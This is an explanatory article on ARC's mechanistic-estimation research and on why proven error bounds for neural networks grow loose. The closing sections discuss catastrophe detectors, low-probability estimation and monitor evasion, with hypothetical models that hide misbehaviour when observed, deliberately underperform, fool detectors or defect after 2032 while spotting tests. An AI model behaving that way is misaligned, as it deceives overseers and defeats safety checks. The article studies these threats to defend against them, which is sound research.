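The counting is easy here because each gate is one of two kinds. But a network's weights are real numbers, and the length of a pattern's description depends on the language used. ARC suggests starting from a generic explanation with many adjustable parameters and tuning it automatically to minimise total surprise. How to choose the generic form remains an open question, and a poor choice could make a simple pattern look complex.

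### The matching sampling principle

Researchers can score an explanation without knowing what score is good enough. In 2025 ARC adopted the more concrete target of estimating a network's average output at least as well as random sampling does. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, presents the matching sampling principle as a conjecture that a mechanistic algorithm can estimate anything sampling can, and at least as well.

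To make this precise, take a network M with weights θ, and an estimator that receives the weights, some advice about their structure, and a tolerance ε. A smaller ε demands more accuracy and allows more time. ARC conjectures that for every architecture there is an estimator, and for every setting of the weights there is advice no longer than a fixed multiple of the weights, such that:

- **Time.** The estimator takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network on 1/ε² inputs.
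- **Accuracy.** Its squared error is no larger than one would expect from averaging the outputs on 1/ε² random inputs.
- **Method.** It is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces the answer from the structure of the network.

With ε = 0.01, for example, the estimator has to match an average over 10,000 samples in about the time it takes to run them.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the conjecture isn't fully formal either. Its working rule is that an estimator should never assume unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Suppose a network has n-bit inputs, the advice suggests an average output of 0, and the estimator tries a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at about 1. A mechanistic estimator has to return 100/2ⁿ, because the hundred observed 1s give no structural reason to revise the estimate of 0 for the other inputs. ARC accepts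 this seemingly obtuse answer because it is worried about models that behave well whenever anyone looks. If the network does output 1 on every input, ARC expects there to be a short reason, which the advice should supply.

That expectation is the main argument for the principle. Suppose a simple estimate is that a circuit with 100 input bits outputs TRUE on 50% of inputs, and the real figure is 49%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the gap. ARC reasons that a gap too large to be chance must have a cause. Some gates might share inputs, like the brackets containing x₂, and the advice can include this fact. Or perhaps only the first 10 bits matter, and the circuit outputs TRUE on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The advice can then list those bits, and the estimator can try all the combinations. If it only has time for half of them, it uses 50% for the rest and still does slightly better than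 sampling. ARC therefore aims only to match sampling in general, but expects to beat it easily on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

#### Advice that contains the answer

As stated so far, the conjecture is trivial, because the advice could be the network's average output and the estimator could copy it. This would meet all the conditions on time and accuracy without explaining anything.

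ARC's repair is to ask many questions at once. It splits the network's input into a context c and a remaining part x. The estimator must give the average over x for a randomly chosen c, which it learns only after the advice is fixed. The accuracy condition becomes:

E_c[(estimate − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))]

The left side is the estimator's squared error, averaged over contexts. The right side is the squared error expected from 1/ε² samples, averaged the same way. If c has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ contexts. That is far too many for the advice to list an answer for each, so it has to contain something that helps with contexts in general.

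The estimator only has to be accurate on average over contexts. ARC can't require accuracy on every context, because a context could encode an arbitrary program, and advice written beforehand couldn't explain every such program. Accuracy on average is a reasonable test of understanding, but the estimator may still do badly on some contexts.

### How to estimate an output without running the network

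One can deduce a neuron's average output from its weights without running any inputs through it. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂), where each input is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The sum 3x₁ + 4x₂ is also Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 3² + 4² = 25, so its standard deviation is 5. The average of ReLU over such a distribution is the standard deviation divided by √(2π), which gives about 1.995. Averaging the outputs for 10,000 random samples would typically give an answer that was off by about 0.03.

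In a deeper network, the outputs of the first layer are no longer Gaussian, because ReLU sets negative values to zero. The next layer adds many of these outputs together, and the sums are close to Gaussian again, but small deviations remain and affect later layers. ARC's method, cumulant propagation, keeps a summary of these deviations and updates it layer by layer.

Cumulants are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. First-order cumulants are the neurons' means, and second-order ones are their variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far the distribution departs from one. The method starts with the known cumulants of the input. At each matrix multiplication, it calculates the new cumulants from the weights. It replaces each ReLU with a polynomial that fits it well over the likely range of values, then uses a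 formula to calculate the cumulants of the result. The first-order cumulant at the end is the mean of the output.

The approximation comes from tracking cumulants only up to some order K. A layer of 256 neurons has 256 means, a table of 65,536 variances and covariances, and a table of 16.8 million third-order cumulants. A higher K usually gives a more accurate answer in a wide network but requires much more computation.

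This is similar to a compact proof, but a compact proof uses the worst case for whatever its calculation leaves out, while cumulant propagation treats the omitted part as having no systematic effect.

### Results on random networks

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) tested the method on randomly initialised, untrained networks. These networks consist only of layers in which each neuron receives the output of every neuron in the layer before. The task is to use a particular network's weights to estimate its average output over Gaussian inputs.

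Their main theorem compares how much computation the estimate and sampling need. One run of a network of width n takes about n² operations, so sampling needs about n²/ε² operations to bring the squared error down to about ε². The best version of cumulant propagation needs about n/ε², which is n times fewer. The theorem holds on average over random weights, for a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions, and ε² of at most about 1/n². It ignores constant factors, so it doesn't establish how wide a network has to be before cumulant propagation needs fewer operations than sampling.

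Wu and colleagues therefore ran experiments on ReLU networks with widths of 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers. They tracked cumulants up to order 1, 2, 3 or 4, and averaged the results over five random seeds. To get the true values, they ran each network on 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) samples.

At width 256, the better versions of cumulant propagation beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they fell behind sampling once the order reached 4. Spreading the sample points evenly, a standard improvement on random sampling, gained a factor of 1 to 10, much less than cumulant propagation gained in the shallower networks. Cumulant propagation's advantage was greater for rare outputs, which is why ARC hopes to use it to estimate the probability of rare catastrophes.

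In wide networks, the squared error fell in proportion to 1/nᴷ, matching the theory, so doubling the width cut it about eightfold when K was 3. This scaling depended on two corrections that came out of the error analysis. Two different neurons in a wide random network are only weakly correlated, but a neuron is perfectly correlated with itself, and terms in which the same neuron appears repeatedly don't shrink as the network grows. The corrections treat those terms separately. Without them, the error stopped falling with width. A plausible heuristic can therefore leave out something important, and here it took a mathematical analysis to identify what was missing.

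The comparisons count operations rather than time. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because ARC hasn't tried to optimise the code. Wu and colleagues also used the estimates to train a small network to imitate another. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

The theorem proves that the estimator is accurate on average over random networks, but it does not give a certain limit on the estimator's error for any particular network.

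Earlier in the same programme, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* described mechanistic estimates for other random problems, none of which involves anything learned. The methods roughly matched or beat sampling at estimating the chance that a random direction lies on the right side of many random planes, and the number of solutions to a random logic puzzle. They fell further behind sampling on the permanent of a random matrix, a quantity similar to a determinant.

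### An open contest on deeper networks

ARC's algorithms are weakest on deep networks, and in May 2026 it launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge, a contest to improve on them. Entrants write a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average activations of its final layer within a fixed budget of operations. AIcrowd, which runs the contest, accepts any method, including plain sampling. ARC strongly expects the best algorithms to avoid sampling entirely, so the contest is also a small test of the matching sampling principle.

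The ARC challenge has no final result yet. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the first phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, the second uses networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep, and submissions close on 17 October 2026. The organisers will then rank the entries on networks that nobody has seen.

One entry from the first phase goes somewhat against ARC's expectation. skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, reports a score 4.2 times better than the contest's sampling reference on 50 public networks, where the score combines error with computation used. The entry runs every network on the same fixed set of points, chosen so that their average is exactly right for any polynomial up to degree 5. This method is similar to sampling and hardly mechanistic in ARC's sense, since it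 learns about the network by running it. The result is some evidence that better-chosen inputs are a strong competitor to mechanistic methods on narrow, deep networks, where ARC's published methods do badly. But it is a single self-reported result on a public test set, and a mechanistic entry may still win.

### From random weights to trained ones

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, because every network starts out random. The inductive step, which ARC expects to be much harder, would be a way to update the explanation each time training changes the weights.

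Cumulant propagation works on random networks because high-order relationships among neurons are usually negligible there, but training can make particular ones important. For example, if three neurons each output +1 or −1 equally often, and the third is always the product of the other two, any two of them look independent. An estimator that tracks only pairs would put the chance that all three are +1 at one in eight, when it is actually one in four. A trained network could contain relationships like this among many more neurons, and there are far too many possible combinations to track them all, so the advice would have to include which ones matter.

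ARC has made the most progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where the first layer of weights is random and only the second is trained. It knows that the advice for these networks should contain tables of coefficients that describe the network as a polynomial, and it believes an algorithm can learn those tables during training. By late 2025 it had made substantial progress on using the tables but had no complete solution. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC researcher Mike Winer, speaking only for himself, writes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of identifying structure and using it in an estimate, and that continued failure to find good toy examples "will be a huge red flag".

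In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, divides the programme into two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He thinks this is very likely, since mathematicians and physicists have nearly always explained surprising results eventually, and he sees neural networks as more complex than their examples but not different in kind. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon, so if gradient descent can produce a network, it can also produce an explanation of that network. He rates the second bet at "less than 50-50". In a reply to a comment, he adds that ARC can't yet succeed even for the simplest networks, and that explaining AlgZoo, its collection of small trained models, would be a huge milestone.

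ARC's two bets correspond to the two problems of seeking proofs, which are whether a short proof exists and whether anyone can find it. ARC is in a better position than proof-seekers on the first problem. For example, there may be no short proof that a hash function's outputs are evenly spread, but "treat them as random" is a good heuristic explanation. ARC has not yet shown a comparable advantage in finding explanations.

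A method for trained language models would also have to handle real text, which doesn't follow a known formula. Analysing the model can't reveal how often people ask for help with homework, for example. Winer argues that it is fine to learn such facts by sampling, because nothing has optimised the world's data to fool us, whereas training has optimised the model to look good. He would use samples to build a model of the data, then reason mechanistically about what the network does with it.

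Estimates still require a specification, because an estimator needs a well-defined quantity to estimate. "The probability that the model does harm" is no easier to define for an estimate than for a theorem. Winer says the most neglected part of ARC's agenda is the question of what to align models to.

### An estimate can be wrong in the dangerous direction

The main objection to ARC's approach is that an estimate is no guarantee if new information can overturn it. A sound verifier given a false explanation still returns a true bound, though a weak one, whereas an estimator given a false or incomplete explanation can return a wrong estimate with high confidence. If a network contains a mechanism for misbehaving that nobody has pointed out, an estimator that presumes independence calculates as if the mechanism were absent.

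ARC prefers to let its estimator use advice without verifying it. ARC considered requiring advice that the estimator could verify, but calculated that this would multiply the running time by the size of the network, which is a factor of a billion for a model with a billion weights. Relying on unverified advice would rule the method out for Dalrymple and colleagues, who want an upper limit on the probability of failure that is certain to hold if the world model is right.

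The problem is worse when a network's structure is hidden. Winer notes that most cryptographers believe indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way to scramble any program so that no observer with realistic computing power can learn more from the code than from watching its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights like this, analysing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. Compact proofs would face the same obstacle, since nobody could find the structure to base a short proof on. But the search for a proof would fail visibly, while an estimator might give a reassuring answer that was wrong.

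In reply, ARC proposes building the explanation alongside the network. An explaining algorithm would observe all of training, including the random starting weights and each batch of data, and would add to the explanation as each step added structure to the weights. This might make it easy to record a mechanism that would be impossible to find in the finished weights. ARC's version of the matching sampling principle for this setting is a conjecture that every training algorithm, even one designed to produce misleading networks, has an explaining algorithm that takes at most a constant multiple of the training time and produces what the estimator needs.

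Suppose a training algorithm tries many random settings of the weights and keeps the one with the most unusual average output. The average is unusual only by chance, so nothing in the chosen weights explains it. An explainer that watched the search can report how the weights were selected, and the estimator can allow for it. Someone who saw only the final weights might have to run the network many times to discover the same thing. ARC accepts unverified advice for this reason, since an important fact about a network may concern its history and be impossible to confirm from the weights alone.

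If explaining a model takes as long as training it, the whole process takes twice as long, which ARC considers a small burden for avoiding a catastrophe. If the approach succeeds, people could ask questions that testing can't answer. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives the example of a chess program that deliberately plays badly in certain positions. When asked how likely the program is to win from one of those positions, the estimator would return a lower number, though it would never report that the program "isn't trying". The number would be lower because the explanation has to include whatever mechanism makes the program lose.

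The reply addresses the right problem, since a record of training contains information that obfuscation could remove from the weights. But it is still a conjecture about algorithms that nobody has written, even for small networks. It also would not help with models already trained without an explainer. A regulator who receives a mechanistic estimate, unlike one who receives a compact proof, would have to trust that the explainer tracked the training run that produced the model and that nobody had altered its record.

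## Why proven error bounds grow as explanations get shorter

ARC gave up on proofs for large networks because every explanation leaves something out, and a proof has to bound the error that the omitted parts could cause. A shorter explanation omits more. It also leaves less computation for working out how the omitted parts combine, so the proof has to allow for the worst combination, which can give an error vastly larger than the real one.

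### Adding up small errors

Suppose, for illustration, that an explanation omits 4,096 terms, each of which raises or lowers the right answer's lead over a rival by at most 0.01. If every term lowers the lead by the full 0.01, the lead falls by 4,096 × 0.01 = 40.96. If the signs are random and independent, the terms mostly cancel, and the total change is typically about 0.01 × √4,096 = 0.64.

Now suppose the explained part of the model gives the right answer a lead of 5. The proof fails because the error bound, 40.96, is larger than that lead. But if the terms have random signs, the chance that they wipe out the lead is less than one in ten trillion, so the model almost never gets the answer wrong.

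The worst-case error grows in proportion to the number of omitted terms, while the typical error grows only with the square root of that number. For the proof to work, researchers would need an explanation about eight times as precise, with errors of at most 0.0012 per term. They could also add up the actual terms for each input, which gives a tight bound but requires the computation that the explanation was supposed to avoid.

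### Passing errors through layers

Depth makes the problem worse because each layer acts on the errors of the layers before it. If each layer can multiply an incoming error by at most 1.5, then 60 layers can multiply it by up to 1.5⁶⁰, or about 37 billion. With a factor of 1.01 per layer, the total is less than 2, so a modest difference per layer determines whether the final bound is useful.

Such a factor is called a Lipschitz bound. If a layer has Lipschitz bound L, then moving its input by some distance moves its output by at most L times that distance. Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, gives a computer-checked proof of how errors combine. Suppose the explanation of layer i is off by at most εᵢ. The error after each layer is at most L times the error before it, plus that layer's own ε, so for the whole model:

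total error ≤ sum over layers i of εᵢ × (product of the Lipschitz bounds of all later layers)

Multiplying the layers' bounds gives a pessimistic result because a layer usually enlarges errors in some directions much more than in others. The product covers the worst case, where the error leaving each layer points in exactly the direction that the next layer enlarges most.

### Four noisy matrices

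The same thing happens inside the single attention head of the four-number transformer. Its attention table is nearly rank one, but multiplying out the four matrices that produce it takes too much computation for a short proof, which has to approximate each matrix separately.

Gross and colleagues split each of the two larger matrices in the model they studied most closely into two simple patterns and a remainder, and each of the two smaller ones into one simple pattern and a remainder. Expanding the product then gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 terms. 35 of them include at least one simple pattern, so they take little computation. The other term is the product of the four remainders, whose entries look like random draws from a bell curve.

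As before, the proof only needs a limit on how much entries in the same row of this last term differ. The largest difference is just under 1.85. Moving up one number in the vocabulary adds about 7 to the attention score in the same units, so the largest difference equals about a quarter of a step and the term barely affects the model.

The next table shows the limits that different methods can establish, where v is the vocabulary size and d is the model width. The last column gives each limit in steps between neighbouring numbers.

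| Method | Cost grows as | Limit | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything out (true value) | v²d | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Max row-diff trick on partly multiplied matrices | vd² | 7.94 | 1.1 |
| Largest singular value of the product | vd² | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Largest singular values of the four matrices, multiplied | vd² | 43 | 6 |
| Max row-diff trick, one matrix at a time | vd | 97 | 14 |
| Frobenius norms of the four matrices, multiplied | vd | 2,732 | 390 |

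A matrix's largest singular value is the most it can stretch any vector. The four remainders have largest singular values of about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4. Multiplying these values allows for the unlikely case in which all the directions of greatest stretch line up. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, takes less computation but gives a looser bound, because it counts all of a matrix's stretching as if it happened in one direction.

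The whole vocabulary spans only 63 steps, so a limit of 390 steps can't rule out any pattern of attention. With a limit of 14, the proof can guarantee that the largest number gets the most attention only if it exceeds the others by about 15 or more, which happens in a little over a third of sequences. In this model, switching from using partly multiplied matrices to using one matrix at a time lowers the proven accuracy from 63.5% to 29.3%.

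Gross and colleagues say in their main text that approximating the factors separately leads to a trivial bound. But in their appendix they describe a bound of 43 as "still usable, but pretty big", and only 2,732 as unusably large. How badly errors compound depends a great deal on the method, and one trick reduced the bound 28-fold without increasing the asymptotic compute required. However, these bounds are for a product of only four matrices within one layer.

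### Bounds for trained language models

Andric applied the composition theorem to TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters and 22 blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP. The replacement blocks copy the original weights, so the only errors are small numerical differences between two ways of running the same calculation. The largest error in the five blocks Andric lists was about 0.04.

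Even so, the worst-case bound is too loose to be useful. The Lipschitz bounds for those five blocks range from about 160,000 to 600,000. If the other blocks are similar, the theorem allows an error in the first block to grow by a factor of more than 10¹⁰⁰, whereas the largest error Andric observed anywhere in the model was about 2.13. The bound also isn't fully proved, because the block errors come from ten test prompts and the limits for the MLPs hold only within a small region.

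In a separate experiment, Andric shrank the output of one MLP to a third of its size. The largest change was about 4.3 at that block and 42 at the end of the model, six blocks later. That is growth by a factor of about 1.5 per block, which is enough to matter in a deep model but far below 160,000.

Other measurements suggest that real errors often grow slowly or die out. In *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers*, Basu, Basu and Deb (2026) added small disturbances to six language models with 117 million to 8 billion parameters and tracked the size of the error relative to the signal. In GPT-2 Small, the relative error shrank at every layer. In the four largest models, it shrank at half to two-thirds of the layers, and the most it grew at any one layer was 11% to 33%. They contrast this with worst-case products for deep networks, which typically far exceed 10¹⁰. Because their figures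 come from particular inputs, they describe them as a diagnostic, not a guarantee. Their computer-checked theorems cover only the matrix multiplications, not the nonlinear steps.

The same study also shows why we can't assume that omitted parts are harmless. When Basu and colleagues drastically compressed one first-layer matrix of the 468 in GPT-2 Small, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose from 23 to about 460,000. Compressing the corresponding matrix in most later layers made almost no difference. An explanation that leaves out the wrong matrix can therefore fail completely, so someone has to check which matrices it can't leave out.

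*Interactions between crosscoder features* identifies a different bottleneck for larger models, in that researchers have had to write the proofs by hand. But the bounds from its general method are still vacuous for a full model, which suggests that automating the proofs won't be enough while errors compound between layers.

Two recent papers avoid the problem by proving narrower claims. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) bounds how attention heads in pretrained transformers behave on inputs close to a given one, and finds that heads which look alike on a single input can differ sharply on nearby inputs. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) modifies models so that a solver can check claims about individual circuits. Neither paper bounds a whole language model's performance over a distribution of text.

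### Is a lack of structure really so hard to prove?

A proof wouldn't have to allow for the worst combination if it could show that no pattern makes the omitted terms line up. ARC thinks such proofs are generally out of reach, and its examples include π, cryptographic hash functions and the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. This seems to be true, and a rough probabilistic argument supports it, but nobody has proved it. ARC also mentions how gas spreads through a room, which is easy to predict but very hard to derive from a formal model of the particles.

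None of these examples is a theorem about neural networks, and ARC calls the difficulty a "common mathematical intuition". Some of the analogies are loose. The claims about π and Collatz cover infinitely many cases, while a network has finitely many weights. A computer can instantly settle the question about the four remainders above by multiplying them out. Mathematicians have proved that certain generalisations of the Collatz problem are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every case, but that result doesn't apply to a fixed, finite network. Hash functions are the closest analogy. They are also finite, so one could in principle check every input, but there are far too many inputs and nobody knows a shortcut.

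For neural networks, the claim is best understood as a conjecture about proof length. The noise often cannot be proved harmless with much less computation than it takes to calculate its effect directly. Gross and colleagues present a version of this conjecture as speculation. They suspect that in many cases no short description that people could understand explains why errors don't build up across layers.

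Their own results only partly support the conjecture. They found no method that came close to the true value of 1.85 without multiplying out the matrices. But with the max row-diff trick they did obtain a usable bound using the least computation, which they remark might seem infeasible. People have been looking for short proofs for only a few years, so failure to find one is weak evidence that none exists.

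The dispute between ARC and those who use proofs to grade explanations depends partly on whether this conjecture is true. If it is, the bounds may be vacuous even when researchers completely understand the meaningful parts of a network, and grading explanations by proof will undervalue good ones. If it is false, a loose bound usually means that researchers have missed something.

### Training the noise away

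Once researchers can explain what a network does, they could train it further to match the explanation, so that less of its behavior is unexplained. They could also constrain training from the start so that no layer can enlarge errors by much.

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues tried the second approach in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025). Their constraints gave a small image classifier a Lipschitz bound of 15, compared with 7,619 for an ordinary network with the same 45% accuracy. The constrained network was also more robust to images altered to fool it. A transformer with 2 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare, reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2.

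The results were much worse for a transformer with 145 million parameters trained on internet text. Holding the bound below 10 reduced its accuracy at predicting the next token to 21%, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained model. To match the unconstrained model, Newhouse and colleagues had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. In practice, this model stayed far from that worst case. Its largest internal value on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 for the unconstrained model.

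The figure of 10²⁶⁴ is so large partly because Newhouse and colleagues combined the layers' separate bounds in the simplest way, by adding and multiplying them. They note that tighter methods exist, but such a method would have to reduce the figure by more than 250 orders of magnitude to give a useful bound. Constrained training seems to make real errors smaller without making them easy to bound.

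On present evidence, this remedy removes nearly half of a modest language model's accuracy. Any guarantee would also apply only to the retrained model, not to one already in use. Training a model to match an explanation may also remove abilities that the explanation failed to cover. Newhouse and colleagues didn't test that version, and it might reduce accuracy less, since it would target the errors that a proof has to bound and leave the rest of the network alone.

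### Swapping the noise for random numbers

If researchers believe the remainder is noise, they can replace it with numbers drawn at random from the same distribution. The signs in the altered model are then random, so the square-root calculation applies, and nobody has to prove that the original weights lacked a pattern.

Gross and colleagues made this substitution for the four remainders of the attention table. Over 100 random replacements, the largest row difference averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The real value, 1.85, is about four standard deviations above that average, so the "noise" had some structure. They found that its errors tend to be larger for larger numbers, and suggest that this comes from the training data. When the largest number in a sequence is high, the gap between it and the second largest is usually wider, so an error there does less damage and training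 does less to remove it.

The pattern is harmless in this model because 1.85 is only a quarter of a step. But a calculation that treated the remainder as random would have ruled out a value of 1.85 as practically impossible, and the weights showed no visible sign of the pattern. Training produced the pattern and might produce larger departures from randomness in a bigger network.

The swap also means that the guarantee covers only the randomised copy, not the original model. Developers would have to deploy the copy and accept its performance, which will be worse if the remainder contained something useful. The same researchers reported very preliminary signs of this in networks that do modular addition, where randomising the remainder seemed to loosen the bounds about as steeply as worst-case proof did. If that holds up, much of what looks like unprovable noise is unexplained structure, and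 cases like the attention table, where the noise is nearly random but the proven bound is still loose, are fairly rare.

### Letting the bound fail occasionally

The remaining option is to keep the original weights and accept a bound that has a small chance of being false. This works best when the checker supplies the randomness. The product of the four remainders has a Frobenius norm of about 12, which limits the row difference to about 17, compared with 97 for the least compute-intensive method that gives a certain bound.

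Calculating that norm exactly takes more computation than the least compute-intensive proofs allow, but a checker can estimate it. The checker multiplies random vectors by the four matrices in turn and measures the lengths of the results. Doing this for each vector takes computation proportional to the number of weights. With enough vectors, the estimate is very unlikely to be much too low, whatever pattern the weights contain, provided that whoever chose the weights could not predict the vectors. This method requires no assumptions about the noise.

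However, the method relies on the remainder being a product of matrices. A matrix applies the same linear rule to every vector, so a few random vectors are enough to estimate its overall size. A network with nonlinear layers can behave well on every input the checker draws and still enlarge errors enormously on a few others. Random checks of a deep network can therefore support claims about typical inputs but can't bound the errors on the rarest ones. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might overcome compounding errors by moving from worst-case to typical-case guarantees, which is the direction ARC has taken with heuristic explanations.

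## What worst-case and average-case guarantees say about safety

Moving from worst-case to typical-case guarantees may give up protection against rare disasters, depending on what "worst case" means. Participants in the debate conflate three meanings of the term.

- Over inputs, a guarantee can hold for every single one or only for the average.
- Over the unexplained parts of the model, a calculation can assume that they do as much damage as possible or that they behave like noise.
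- Over the situations a model meets after deployment, a guarantee can cover whatever happens or only inputs that follow some fixed distribution D.

Compact proofs combine average-case and worst-case guarantees. Gross and colleagues prove a theorem about average accuracy, so it is an average-case result over inputs. Pessimal ablation makes it a worst-case result over the unexplained parts of the model. The theorem doesn't cover a change of circumstances, because they fix the input distribution D before the proof starts.

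| Method | Inputs | Unexplained parts | Situations after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | Average over the tests | Included, since the whole model runs | Must resemble the tests |
| Local robustness proof | Every input near a given one | Worst case | Must stay near that input |
| Compact proof of accuracy | Average over D | Worst case | Must follow D |
| ARC's mechanistic estimate | Average over D | Presumed to have no systematic effect | Must follow D, but ARC wants D to be very wide |

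An argument about one kind of worst case often fails for another. Error bounds that grow rapidly across layers come from the unexplained parts of the model, while jailbreaks come from particular inputs. A proof can make extremely pessimistic assumptions about the weights and still not rule out a disaster on a particular input.

### What 95% leaves open

For a model with the average figures from the four-number experiment, the cubic proof guarantees an accuracy of at least 0.9531, which allows about 787,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs. The model's true accuracy is 0.9992, so it gets about 13,000 wrong.

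The theorem gives only the total, while the record of the calculation also shows which groups of inputs passed. The 13,000 inputs that the model gets wrong must all be among the 787,000 that the proof failed to cover, but the proof does not separate them from the other 774,000, which the model gets right.

One could use that record to get a guarantee about individual inputs. A filter would refuse every sequence outside the groups that passed, and the model would be right on all the rest. The filter would refuse 4.7% of inputs, nearly all of which the model would have got right. This method is useless for language models so far, because a vacuous bound means that no inputs passed, so the filter would refuse everything.

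Without a filter, a lower bound on average accuracy rules out every mistake only if it is so close to 100% that a mistake on even one input would violate it. The four-number model has 16,777,216 possible inputs, so the bound would have to exceed 1 − 1/16,777,216, or about 0.99999994. A proven bound of 95% could still hold if someone planted a backdoor that made the model fail on one more sequence.

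### One query in a billion

Suppose a language model does something disastrous on one query in a billion. Let the score f be 1 when an output is harmless and 0 when it isn't, so the model's true average is 0.999999999. A proven lower bound excludes harm at this rate only if it is above 0.999999999, so it has to be tight to nine decimal places. The cubic proof misses the true accuracy by 0.046, which is 46 million times the rate of harm in this example.

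Such a rate matters because language models receive billions of queries every day, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. If one query in a billion led to the disaster, it would happen at least once a day on average.

Testing can't easily confirm a rate this low either. If the harm rate is p, the chance that n random tests produce no harmful output is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn). For 95% confidence that the rate is below p, this chance must be at most 5%, so pn must be about 3. With p at one in a billion, testers need about 3 billion samples without a single harmful output. An automated judge that checked all of these outputs, with one false alarm per million, would flag about 3,000 harmless ones for people to review. If the judge missed harmful outputs, the test couldn't establish that the rate is below p.

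Testing for larger harms requires far more random samples. Suppose a model answers a billion queries a day, and we want the chance that it causes a catastrophe within a year to be below one in a thousand. The rate per query must then be below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. Confirming this by random testing would take about 10¹⁵ samples with no catastrophe, which is 3,000 years of the model's normal traffic.

### When the inputs change

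A proof and a test both give a harm rate under D. Let R be the largest factor by which deployment makes any input more likely than it is under D. Then, for a fixed model,

P(harm in deployment) ≤ R × P(harm under D).

If people's habits drift and some questions become up to a thousand times more common, the rate of harm can rise from 10⁻⁹ to at most 10⁻⁶. But an attacker who knows an input that reliably triggers the harm can send it every time, however rare it was under D.

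By the same reasoning, an average-case guarantee could become a worst-case one. Suppose D gives every input anyone might send a probability of at least δ, and the model always gives the same output to the same input. If the model's harm rate under D is below δ, none of those inputs can cause harm, because a single harmful input would raise the rate to at least δ. But δ is about 10^−4,699 if D makes all 1,000-token inputs equally likely. Sampling can't measure a rate that small, so someone has to deduce it from the model's structure or choose a narrower D.

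### Training against a catastrophe detector

ARC starts from a simple plan for making a model safe. Developers build a catastrophe detector that marks each output as catastrophic or not, perhaps by having several language models investigate the output together. They then search for a distribution of inputs on which the detector flags the model's outputs as often as possible, and at the same time train the model so that its outputs are flagged as rarely as possible. Developers may be unable to run the detector on every output in deployment, because it can take much longer to run than the model.

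ARC considers this a reasonable start with at least two serious flaws. One is that a model smarter than the detector could learn to fool it. ARC hopes to address this with mechanistic anomaly detection, which would explain why outputs normally pass the detector and flag any output that passes for an unusual reason. According to Mike Winer of ARC, nobody has turned this approach into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and work on it is mostly on hold.

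The other flaw is that both halves of the plan need the probability that the detector goes off, and sampling can't provide it if catastrophes are rare. Training on samples also provides no signal about an event that never appears in them. ARC calls this problem low-probability estimation. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defines it as efficiently estimating the probability that a model's output has some formal property, on a specified input distribution, when that probability is too small to estimate by random sampling.

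To illustrate how understanding could help, ARC describes a detector that goes off only if three conditions all hold. Each holds for one input in a million, and we can tell from the model's structure that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Observing one directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about 3 million in total. The result is rough, since a million samples contain only one example of each condition on average. With a hundred times as many samples, each estimate would typically be accurate to within about 10%, and the total would still be only 300 million.

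The estimate in this example holds only if the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. This is especially worrying with a deceptive model, because one part could coordinate the others. Winer describes the goal as breaking the model into pieces that can't conspire, and he warns that studying simple pieces isn't enough, because deception would arise from how they interact.

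#### A model that waits for 2032

In his talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton describes a model that always checks what year it is. Before 2032 it behaves perfectly, and from 2032 it does something completely different. Testers could try to trigger the change with newspaper articles dated 2032 or later, but an intelligent model might notice an inconsistency, such as an implausible president, and conclude that it was being tested.

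Low-probability estimation would make the testers' job easier because they wouldn't need to produce one convincing set of articles. They could randomise the president's name and every other detail they were unsure of, so that at least a few combinations would convince the model. Analysing the model's internals might then reveal three neurons that each check one detail, and show that the model would misbehave if all three fired. The estimator could assign a probability to this without finding an input that caused it, and training could reduce that probability.

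That probability may be extremely small. If a convincing article needs ten correct details, and a random choice gets each one right one time in a thousand, the estimator has to distinguish 10⁻³⁰ from zero. Wu and Hilton add that the definition of catastrophe has to be very demanding, so that the model can't meet it by accident. Otherwise, harmless flukes would make up most of the estimated probability.

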